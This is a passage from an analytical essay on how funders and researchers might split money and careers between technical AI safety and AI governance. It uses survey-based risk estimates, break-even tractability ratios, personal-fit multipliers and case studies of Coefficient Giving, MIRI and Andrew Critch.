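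Percentage increases are convenient because respondents don't need to know what a research group costs, but a funder still has to convert them into people or money. McAleese's corrected lists have 604 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs, so 50% more means 302 technical people or about 245 governance people. The example answers imply an average reduction of 0.0066 points for each extra technical person and 0.0123 for each extra governance person. This makes governance about 1.9 times as valuable per person, although the total reductions differ by a factor of only 1.5.

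With logarithmic returns, the first extra people would each remove slightly more risk than these averages. A 50% increase removes *r* × *k* × ln(1.5) points, where *r* is the risk and *k* is tractability. For technical research, *r* × *k* is therefore 2 / 0.405, or about 4.9, and the next person would remove 4.9 / 604, or about 0.0082 points. The same calculation gives 0.0151 points for governance. The funder needs only the product of *r* and *k*, so it doesn't matter that nobody has estimated them separately.

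The wording should prevent the misunderstandings that affected the summit survey. It should specify that new money pays for the extra effort, so that nothing else loses funding. It should also give a start date and duration, because 50% more research for one year is very different from 50% more until AGI arrives. Respondents also need to know whether evaluators and AI companies' safety staff count as technical safety or governance. They should be free to give a number above 30% for any of the increases, since some may think that more lobbying or more research would make things worse.

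Rounding can hide small differences. If the example respondent rounded every answer to the nearest 5%, the four estimates would be 30, 30, 25 and 25. Technical research would then seem to have no effect, governance would seem to remove 5 points, and the interaction would disappear. It might help to ask respondents to imagine 1,000 worlds that end in catastrophe and estimate how many each increase would have saved. A reduction of 2 points out of 30 corresponds to about 67 of those worlds, 3 points to 100, and 6 points to 200.

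The interaction is the least reliable result because it depends on all four estimates. If each could be off by 1 point in either direction, the true interaction could be anywhere from −3 to 5. A funder making one small grant can ignore the interaction, but one large enough to expand both fields would want many survey responses before relying on it.

All four estimates should be on the same page, so that respondents give them in the same mood. If a gloomy mood raises all four numbers, the reductions may change much less than the total. Analysts should calculate each respondent's reductions first and then average them, since subtracting one median from another can give a misleading result, as with the 15 points from the 2020 survey.

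The questionnaire should also ask which field each respondent works in. Suppose 40 technical researchers think that more technical work would remove 4 points of risk and more governance work 2, while 20 governance researchers think the reverse. The averages are 3.3 points for technical work and 2.7 for governance, but only because the survey reached more technical researchers. Both would be 3 if the two fields had equal weight. The most informative answers may come from people who think the other field would do more good, since their own work gives them no reason to say so.

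Finally, respondents should say how confident they are in each reduction, preferably by giving a range. Someone who knows alignment research well may be fairly sure about the 2 points but guessing about the 3. Clarke and colleagues asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, and a similar rule would be sensible here. It would shrink the sample, particularly for the estimate with more of both, but the remaining answers would be more informative.

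### Limits of the questionnaire

Nobody could check the four estimates against events, because only one level of effort will occur. Even for that level, whether a catastrophe happens is weak evidence about whether its chance was 28% or 30%. Forecasters who have done well on other questions might deserve more weight, but nobody has a record of successfully predicting how much extra governance work reduces existential risk.

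Some respondents might also use the proportional rule without noticing. A person who blames coordination failure for most of the risk may assume that governance work would reduce the risk more than technical work would. The organisers could discourage this by asking what the extra people would do and which catastrophe they would prevent. An answer such as "more policy research would help" should reassure a funder much less than one that names a law, the officials who would enforce it and the company it would restrain.

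The 50% increase may also be hard to achieve. If talent is the main constraint, the next 245 governance workers could be less experienced than the current ones, or could come from technical research, which would then shrink. Respondents who assume the recruits will be equally good will give higher numbers than those who consider who is likely to apply.

The answers would also be about whole fields, but funders pay for particular projects. An average of 0.0123 points per extra governance worker could mean that ten people achieve nearly all of the reduction and the other 235 achieve almost nothing. A funder would still have to compare individual proposals and the people behind them to find those ten.

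## Work through a funder's decision

Suppose a funder can pay for one more full-time post and wants to use the 2021 survey by Bensinger despite its faults. An extra post in either field is worth *r* × *k* / *x*, the formula for marginal value. If the two values are equal, governance must be more tractable than technical research by this factor:

break-even ratio = (technical risk / governance risk) × (people in governance / people in technical research)

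The survey's mean answers give the following calculation:

1. Count the mean answer to the shortfall question, 30 points, as technical risk, and the remainder, 10 points, as governance risk. The ratio is 3.
2. Divide about 500 people in governance by about 600 in technical research, which gives 0.83.
3. Multiply the two, which gives 2.5.

An extra governance post is therefore worth more only if governance is over 2.5 times as tractable.

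This result is only an illustration, because the 10 points are a remainder that nobody measured.

### The same calculation with other answers and headcounts

The table repeats the calculation for four readings of the survey and three headcounts. One headcount moves the evaluation teams from technical research to governance, and another adds Olson's estimate of company safety staff to the technical side.

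| Answers used | Technical risk | Remainder | Break-even, 600 technical and 500 governance | Evaluators moved (504 and 589) | Company staff added (892 and 489) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents, means | 30.1 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| All respondents, medians | 20.0 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Strategy respondents only, means | 18.7 | 12.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Technical respondents only, means | 33.6 | 8.4 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 2.2 |

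Suppose a funder believes governance is twice as tractable as technical safety. With the original headcounts, this funder should pay for a technical post if they use the overall means or the technical researchers' answers, and for a governance post if they use the medians or the strategy researchers' answers. The survey can't settle which choice is right, because Bensinger did not ask about tractability.

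A single respondent can also change the advice. Removing the person who answered 20% and 90% raises the break-even ratio from the overall means from 2.5 to 2.9. Removing the strategy researcher who answered 80% and 95% lowers the strategy group's ratio from 1.2 to 0.8, so an extra governance post would be worth more even if governance were slightly less tractable. Using medians instead of means gives ratios of 2.2 for strategy researchers and 1.5 for technical researchers.

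The headcounts matter about as much as the choice of respondents. Across the plausible range of headcounts, the ratio from the overall means could be anywhere from 1.0 to 5.8. Either choice could change the decision of a funder who thinks governance is two or three times as tractable as technical safety, but not of one who is sure it is ten times as tractable.

The break-even ratio of 2.5 is also per post, but a funder needs a ratio per dollar. If a technical post costs $300,000 a year, including computing, and a governance post costs $200,000, the same money pays for 1.5 times as many governance posts. The break-even ratio per dollar is then 2.5 / 1.5, or about 1.7.

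### Small and large funders

If technical research has a tractability of 0.1 and governance is three times as tractable, the survey means give an *r* × *k* of 30 × 0.1 = 3 for technical research and 10 × 0.3 = 3 for governance. With 600 people in technical research and 500 in governance, one more technical post removes 3/600, or 0.005 points of risk, and one more governance post removes 3/500, or 0.006 points.

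A small donor should give everything to governance. Splitting the money to be safe would move some of it to technical safety, where it would be a sixth less valuable.

A funder who can add 300 posts changes the size of the fields as it spends. Once the first 100 posts have gone to governance, both fields have 600 people and another post is worth the same in either. The funder should then split the remaining 200 equally, for a total of 100 technical posts and 200 governance posts, with 700 people in each field.

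So "small" means fewer than 100 posts, or $20 million a year if each post costs $200,000. This limit depends heavily on tractability. If governance were four times as tractable, all 300 posts should go to governance, because the values would not be equal until it had 800 people. If it were exactly 2.5 times as tractable, even a fairly small funder could split its money between the two fields.

### How other funders react

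A donor also has to consider how other funders will spend their money. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of public figures and best guesses, lists about $1.8 billion of expected AI safety funding for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of it, so its reaction to the donor's decision usually matters most.

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a governance group that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded. Coefficient Giving can now spend that $1 million elsewhere. If it puts 60% of the money into technical research and the rest into governance, the donor has in effect given $600,000 to technical research and $400,000 to governance. The donor should ask the group what it would have received without the gift, and from whom.

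Sometimes a gift attracts more money instead. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source. For such a group, $1 from another donor can let it accept about $1 more from Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient Giving's money.

Matching doubles the gift's value and halves the break-even ratio to 1.25 only if the matching dollar would otherwise have achieved nothing. If that dollar would have paid for technical research, the gain from matching is the difference in value between a governance dollar and a technical dollar. At a ratio of 2.5 that difference is zero, so the break-even ratio does not change.

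The source of money can matter more in governance than in technical research. A conservative policy group gains credibility from having conservative donors, and a group working on European policy gains it from having European ones. Good Ventures also declines some projects that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding. Coefficient Giving claims that, for these and other reasons, it can typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

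A funder shouldn't multiply the value of governance by two to five because of this claim. The claim covers AI safety as a whole, so some of the advantage applies to technical grants too, and Coefficient Giving has an interest in attracting donors. But a donor whose identity would help a particular policy group has a good reason to favour governance, and that reason doesn't show up in any headcount.

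### When money is not the main shortage

The calculation assumes that the funder finds someone suitable for every post it pays for. Suppose instead that it fills 90% of technical posts within a year but only 60% of governance posts, and the money for the rest goes unspent. The break-even ratio then rises from 2.5 to 2.5 × 0.9 / 0.6, or 3.75. The ratio would fall if technical posts were harder to fill than governance posts.

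Grantmakers were also scarce in 2026. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. A funder in this position could do more by hiring somebody who knows policy than by refining the split between technical safety and governance.

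A commenter on the post found this hard to believe and named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The reply gave several reasons why good groups can still have funding gaps. The groups may want money from other sources, their next project may fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, or Coefficient Giving's staff may not have had time to look at them again. A small donor who knows a group well can help if the group wants other funders or is waiting for another look. If its project fell below the standard, the donor should find out why Coefficient Giving considered it too weak.

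New organisations can be scarce as well. EA Funds argues that more people will found one if they can rely on early funding instead of facing months of uncertain fundraising. It adds that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. If that is right, funders partly cause a shortage of governance applicants through their own behaviour, and a funder should not treat the current number of applications as fixed.

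### Projects that come in one piece

A funder usually can't pay for governance or technical research one position at a time. A new institute, for example, needs a director, an office and several staff before it produces anything.

The formula gives the value of the next post, so it overstates the average value of a large project. In the example above, the first extra governance post is worth 0.006 points. If a single project adds 200 governance posts, it removes

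3 × ln(700 / 500) = 1.01 points

or about 0.005 points per post. That is almost the same as the value of the first technical post. A funder who compared the project with technical research using 0.006 would exaggerate its advantage.

For a project that needs all of its money to start, the funder should multiply the project's value by the chance that the rest of the money arrives, then compare the result with the best other use of the project's full budget. Suppose a governance institute needs $3 million, a funder has $1 million, and there is a 50% chance that others provide the rest. If the institute would return the gift when they don't, the funder loses little by offering it. If the institute would spend it regardless, the funder may be paying for an institute that is never completed.

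A funder who only compared the applications already received would miss some of the best projects, because they don't exist until a funder helps to create them. In its 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving reports that many of its best grants required it to recruit a founder or in effect build the organisation itself. These grants were far above its usual standard, but finding them took a lot of staff time.

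### Spreading money across worldviews

Large funders often divide their money among several worldviews (sets of beliefs about how AI will develop and what would help). These may differ, for example, on whether governments will act once they understand the danger. The table shows how five ways of dividing 300 posts would perform if governance were one, three or six times as tractable as technical research. It uses the same risks and headcounts as before, with a tractability of 0.1 for technical research.

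| Technical / governance posts | Equally tractable | Three times | Six times | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 / 0 | 1.22 points | 1.22 points | 1.22 points | 1.22 points |
| 225 / 75 (proportional rule) | 1.10 | 1.37 | 1.79 | 1.42 |
| 150 / 150 | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.24 | 1.54 |
| 100 / 200 | 0.80 | 1.47 | 2.48 | 1.58 |
| 0 / 300 | 0.47 | 1.41 | 2.82 | 1.57 |

If the three possibilities are equally likely, the last three divisions are almost equally good on average, but their worst cases differ much more. If governance turns out to be no more tractable, putting everything into it removes only 0.47 points, about half of what an even split would remove. A funder who wants to avoid that outcome can choose the even split and give up very little on average.

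The proportional rule does fairly well here too, although it is never the best option in any column.

A small donor has much less reason to fund both fields, because other people's grants already cover them. Splitting $10,000 hardly changes the overall mix of funding, and it makes each grant harder to investigate.

Funding several approaches can also produce information. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, describes funding two groups whose studies disagreed about whether language models make biological attacks easier. Supporting both can be worthwhile even if only one can be right, because a funder who had chosen one in advance might never have seen the contrary evidence.

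### A tractability study or another risk survey

A funder could also spend some of the money on a study to find out which of the three columns is true. If the study succeeded, the funder could choose the best division in each case and remove 1.84 points on average. Without the study, the best division is 63 technical posts and 237 governance posts, which removes 1.59 points. The difference is about 0.24 points, as much as another 55 posts would remove.

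Suppose instead that the funder already knows governance is three times as tractable, but thinks technical failure is equally likely to account for 60% or 80% of the 40 points, roughly the shares implied by the strategy and technical researchers' mean estimates. Learning the true share would be worth about 25 posts, around half the value of learning about tractability. Both values depend on the possibilities chosen.

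Both are upper limits, since no study gives perfect knowledge. A risk survey probably falls further short of its limit, because it measures what researchers believe about the risk rather than the risk itself. A tractability study could examine what happened after earlier grants. Reviewers might take 20 technical and 20 governance grants, ask whether a developer or official did anything differently, and look for similar projects that went ahead without funding. They would still have to judge how much each change reduced the risk.

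A funder who is already confident about tractability gains more from buying a risk survey. Respondents' answers give break-even ratios from 1.2 to 3.4. If the tractability ratio almost certainly lies between 2 and 3, that disagreement matters more than a more precise estimate of tractability.

Neither is worth much to a donor funding a single post. In the example, perfect knowledge of tractability would increase the value of that post by about 15%, so if the post costs $200,000, the donor should pay at most about $30,000 for the knowledge. It would be better to read a study that someone else has paid for.

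### How Coefficient Giving explains its grants

Coefficient Giving's own documents show a large funder reasoning mostly about tractability. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, published in March 2025, chief executive Alexander Berger called the previous year's progress on policy disappointing but said technical safety research had become "increasingly fruitful" (Berger, 2025). On policy, he cited the veto of a California AI safety bill, the lack of meaningful legislation from the US Senate and the growth of an organised lobby against regulation. On the technical side, more capable models allowed researchers to test predictions that had been theoretical.

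Berger also admitted that the organisation had expanded its technical grants too slowly. It had struggled to hire senior staff and had been disappointed by the returns to earlier technical grants, and it did not update fast enough as AI progress changed those returns. A tractability study might have caught this kind of mistake. Another survey of how researchers divide the risk would have been less likely to, since research on the danger could have become easier while the danger stayed the same.

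Coefficient Giving then more than tripled its technical grants in 2025. It says it saw early in the year that technical safety was now held back by a lack of funding and talent, not by a lack of useful research directions. Technical grants rose from 27% to 45% of the total it reports for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Some of the increase corrected earlier underspending, so it does not show how much more tractable the staff thought technical research had become.

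The judgement about policy also changed quickly. In October 2025, seven months after Berger's disappointed assessment, Coefficient Giving wrote that AI progress had increased the political appetite for advocacy and led to many promising new initiatives. Coefficient Giving reported in its update on AI and biosecurity that by 2026 it had hired a new head for its AI policy work in Washington. A split based on answers from 2021 could not have reflected either change.

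Coefficient Giving describes its traditional method as equalising marginal returns, so that another dollar does about as much good in any of its funds. The break-even calculation uses the same principle. But the organisation does not publish the numbers needed to check whether technical and governance grants meet that standard. It also says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its bets across many possible futures. With larger budgets, it now wants staff to focus less on marginal trade-offs and more on ambitious projects.

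Coefficient Giving does not appear to use risk surveys to divide money between technical safety and governance. Berger and Oehlsen are most concerned about extreme misuse, loss of control over AI systems and rapid changes that strain institutions, but they give no probabilities for these dangers. Their strategy includes both technical and policy safeguards, with no fixed share for either.

The documents do cite surveys and forecasts for other purposes. Berger and Oehlsen cite a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which domain experts and expert forecasters estimated that AI systems as good as top virologists at certain tests would increase the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold. It uses that result to argue that donors should act soon, which concerns when and how much to give.

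## Work through a career decision

A funder whose governance grants disappoint can pay for technical research the following year, but researchers can't move ten years of machine learning experience into a policy job the same way. They also can't split one career into small shares, and the choice lasts a long time. According to 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, succeeding in almost any career takes many years and sometimes decades. Researchers therefore have to consider their own skills as well as the state of the two fields.

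### Personal fit

Personal fit is a person's expected output in a post relative to that of the typical person who would otherwise fill it. Somebody with a fit of 2 would produce twice as much as that person. 80,000 Hours treats fit as a multiplier:

total impact = average impact of the option × personal fit

Suppose a machine learning researcher has an offer from each field. The funder's calculation, with the 2021 survey's mean answers and about 600 technical and 500 governance people, gave a break-even ratio of 2.5. That ratio is right for somebody who would be equally productive in both fields. For anyone else, it becomes

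personal break-even ratio = 2.5 × (fit in technical work / fit in governance)

If the researcher would be twice as productive as the typical person in technical work and average in governance, the ratio is 5. They should move to governance only if it is more than five times as tractable as technical work. For someone with the opposite strengths, the ratio is 1.25, so governance needs to be only slightly more tractable.

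The table repeats this for three readings of the survey.

| Person | Strategy respondents' means | All respondents' means | Technical respondents' means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as productive in technical work | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Equally productive in both | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Twice as productive in governance | 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.7 |

Someone who thinks governance is three times as tractable as technical work should choose governance under every reading of the survey if they are better at it. If they are better at technical work, they should choose governance only if they trust the strategy researchers' answers. Going from the lowest survey reading to the highest multiplies the ratio by about 2.8, which is less than the factor of four between the bottom row and the top.

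The formula assumes that the researcher adds one more person to the field. If another candidate would take the post and would otherwise leave the field, the researcher adds only the difference between the two, which is the researcher's fit minus 1. With fits of 2 in technical work and 1.5 in governance, the ratio becomes 2.5 × 1 / 0.5, or 5, instead of 3.3. With a fit of 1 in governance, moving there would achieve nothing, however tractable governance is. The researcher should therefore ask each employer what would happen to the post if they declined. If it would stay empty, the simple formula applies.

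Personal fit also matters less when people can coordinate. Suppose Ana has a fit of 2 in technical work and 1.5 in governance, Ben has 1.5 and 0.5, and there is one post in each field, both equally valuable. If Ana takes the technical post and Ben the governance post, their outputs add up to 2.5. If they swap, the total is 3, even though Ana is better at technical work. The forum entry *Personal fit* says more generally that a job with a lower personal fit may do more for the community.

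### How much output varies between people

Whether a twofold difference is realistic depends on the job. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) reports that in many regular jobs the top 10% of workers produce about a quarter of all output, or 2.5 times the average per person. The differences are larger in research and other complex work. In a study of expert performance that 80,000 Hours quotes, the top 10% made around half of all contributions, or five times the average. Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?* found that the top 1% account for anything from 4% to more than 80% of the total, depending on the field and measure.

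These figures measure actual results, which depend partly on luck. Someone choosing a career needs to know how much of the difference they could have predicted. According to the best study 80,000 Hours found, the best predictors of job performance have a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.65 with it. If performance follows a bell curve and the top tenth produce 2.5 times the average, the tenth of candidates that such a predictor ranks highest would produce only about 1.75 to 2 times the average. A fit of 2 is therefore close to the most that a person could reasonably predict for themselves in an ordinary job, though the limit could be higher in research.

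The evidence is weak in other ways too. Daniel and Todd call their work a shallow literature review, and it left them a little less confident that large predictable differences are widespread. Commenters objected that many of the measures record success instead of output. A bestselling author may be only slightly better than a rival but sell far more books, and researchers tend to cite papers that others already cite. Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017), in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?*, dispute a well-known claim that a few people produce most of the output in ordinary jobs. None of these figures comes from AI safety or governance, where nobody has a good measure of output.

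The researcher also needs the ratio between their fit for technical safety and their fit for governance, which may be closer to 1 than either fit is. General mental ability predicts performance in many fields, so somebody who is very good at technical research may well be above average at policy analysis. Experience is more specific, and after ten years in one field it probably accounts for most of the gap between the two fits.

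Predictable differences in fit are thus about as large as the differences between interpretations of the survey, so a researcher has as much reason to assess their own fit carefully as to study the survey closely.

### Andrew Critch's move into healthcare

Andrew Critch's estimates (35% for loss of control and 50% for a slower extinction) don't fully explain his choice of career. In his 2024 post, he thought that regulation, particularly a ban on fully automated AI research, was the main way to reduce the 35%. A reader who saw only the label "loss of control" would probably have assigned that risk to technical research.

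The slower extinction scenario begins after developers have learned to control their AI systems. Companies automate one industry after another until the economy no longer needs people, and humanity dies out from pollution, lack of resources or war. Critch did not expect obedient AI to prevent this, because some of the people controlling it would accept human extinction. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that between 1% and 10% of AI developers were comfortable with machines replacing humanity. He concluded that people should strengthen industries that serve humans and are of no use to machines, and his favourite was healthcare.

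When a commenter asked whether the two risks overlapped, Critch replied that his 35% included any extinction that began with a loss of control, even if automated industries completed it, so the two numbers could be added. This makes his split clearer than most survey answers. The same commenter doubted that human industries could keep their influence without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch agreed that humans must keep some of that power and gave humanity about a 15% chance of succeeding.

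Several of his other reasons had nothing to do with the size of either risk. He thought he had been good at anticipating technology about five years ahead, so he wanted to work on problems that were not yet obvious. He would find it rewarding to help people with their health even if humanity did not survive. He also wanted more ambitious young people to start useful businesses. He had already made the choice when he wrote the post, since he had been running the company full-time from spring 2022, according to Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch* page. The post may describe his reasons accurately, but it can't show that he estimated the probabilities before he made the choice.

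### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI reached almost the opposite conclusion from the one the proportional rule would suggest. Its staff had given very high answers to Bensinger's question about a shortfall in technical research, yet in 2023 it prioritized policy and communication. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI explained that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development.

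Both reasons concern tractability. MIRI started a new programme of alignment research in 2017, and by December 2020 Nate Soares thought it had largely failed. Then, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, politicians and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader opened by asking attendees for their probability of doom. When MIRI announced the new strategy in January 2024, it wrote that such policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

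One staff member dissented in a footnote to the announcement, accepting a short-term push on policy but stating that they thought MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term was research, especially technical work that could support safety standards. One commenter worried that people hired for their technical knowledge might not be able to do policy and outreach. Another expected the change to win little political influence and to discourage people from technical research.

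MIRI changed direction largely by changing its staff. MIRI (2024) reported that it had spent the year hiring and training people for its new teams. Its Agent Foundations team, which did mathematical research on how intelligent systems reason, left in mid-2024. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group, but decided against both.

Abram Demski lost his job as a result. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision process, and later applications for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. Several people inside and outside MIRI advised him to carry on with roughly the same research, and he expected to do so. MIRI's judgement about the field and his decision could both have been right, because MIRI could hire new people, whereas he would have had to start again.

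MIRI also had enough reserves from large donations in 2020 and 2021 to change course without asking its funders first, but it did not know how many of them would support the new work. Its December 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million against a $6 million target, and returning donors gave 62% of the individual donations. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) then reported gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. An individual who changes fields faces the same uncertainty about funding, usually with much smaller savings.

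### Technical work that supports governance

Some jobs, such as work on verifying agreements, let technical researchers contribute to governance while still using most of their skills. MIRI (2025) described its technical governance team's work on whether anyone could monitor the computing power used for frontier AI, and on what it would take to build chips that report their use and resist tampering. An engineer can work on such a chip, but the project also needs someone who knows which law would require the chip.

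Evaluators are another example, and a funder could count them in either field. Standards work turns a general requirement, such as "adequate safety testing", into something an auditor can measure. MIRI's team took part in the working groups for the European Union's code of practice on AI and tried to make the rules more relevant to misalignment. It also commented on drafts from NIST, the US standards agency. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024.

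These roles can lower the break-even ratio. Suppose the researcher with a fit of 2 in technical work would have a fit of 1 in an ordinary policy job but 1.6 in verification. The break-even ratio for the verification job is 2.5 × 2 / 1.6, or about 3.1, instead of 5. If they think governance is four times as tractable as technical work, they should turn down the policy job but accept the verification job. This assumes that verification is as tractable as governance in general. It may be less tractable if no government wants an agreement to verify, or more tractable if a lack of technical methods is preventing one.

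Such a role also makes it easier to switch to technical safety if the researcher later decides that it matters more, because an employer in that field will probably value two years of building evaluations more than two years of meetings with legislators.

### The cost of switching

Retraining takes time the researcher could have spent working. Suppose they expect to have ten years in which their work can affect how AI develops, and would need two of those years to become useful in policy. Moving would leave them only eight productive years, so the break-even ratio rises from 5 to 5 × 10/8, or 6.25. If they expect five years instead of ten, it rises to 5 × 5/3, or 8.3. People who think AGI is close therefore have more reason to use the skills they already have. They should also judge fit by their likely output over the next few years, whereas 80,000 Hours defines it by long-term productivity.

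Governance fellowships have far fewer places than technical ones. *Announcing* (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025) advertised a small programme with MIRI's technical governance team. It ran for eight weeks in early 2026 and paid $1,200 a week for full-time, mostly remote research. A programme of this length is a fairly quick way to test fit, but someone with a permanent job may have to resign to attend.

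Employers' plans can also change quickly. In December 2025, MIRI did not know whether it would hire one or two people for its communications team or many more, partly because it was unsure of its budget. After the donations of early 2026, it expected to hire much more confidently. For its governance work, it wanted people with policy experience, writers who could explain dense technical ideas clearly, and researchers who could work independently. A technical researcher might already be able to work independently but would need time to gain policy experience.

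Applicants who switch fields also have to outperform people who already have expertise there. A contributor to *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* pointed out that this is true even for someone with the ability to excel in the new field. The contributor was writing about people moving into AI safety, but the same applies to an engineer competing with former congressional staff.

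Quick tests are a sensible start. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* suggests reading about a field for 2 to 5 hours, then talking to people who work in it for 2 to 20 hours. A project of one to four weeks comes next, and only then an internship or degree. For the project, the researcher could write a response to a government consultation and ask an experienced policy analyst to criticise it.

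### Defer to the experts or decide for oneself

Newcomers have good reasons to defer to expert surveys. Respondents have more experience, and an average of many opinions is less likely than one person's view to reflect a single persuasive essay. Newcomers may also favour whichever danger calls for the work they already enjoy. Seeing in a survey that most specialists disagree can at least help them notice this.

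A survey of risk contains no information about the reader's fit for technical safety or governance. It also doesn't show when enough people have acted on its results, so thousands of people using the same result to choose a field could easily overcrowd it. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job* recommends using career advice to find one's own best career, not "the" best careers, and this applies to surveys too.

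Readers can also adapt an argument more easily than a survey median. MIRI's reasoning depends on the premise that alignment research is too slow. A reader who rejects that premise after looking at recent results knows which part of MIRI's conclusion to discard, but can't correct a median in the same way. Judging the arguments takes time and a beginner may do it badly, but it is hard to avoid because the experts disagree and the beginner has to choose which of them to believe.

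80,000 Hours considers intuition an untrustworthy guide to one's own fit for a job. It recommends looking at one's record in similar work and asking people with experience of selecting candidates for the job. Outside assessors can be quite good at recognising weak prospects. A commenter on Daniel and Todd's review cited a Canadian programme that rated inventions. Of those with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. Inventions aren't careers, but the result is a reason to take a discouraging assessment from several employers seriously.

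For the researcher in the example, a month's trial of policy work could matter as much as choosing a different group of experts. If the trial showed that their fit for policy work was also 2, their break-even ratio would fall from 5 to 2.5. Of the survey readings in the table, only the strategy researchers' answers would lower the ratio as much.
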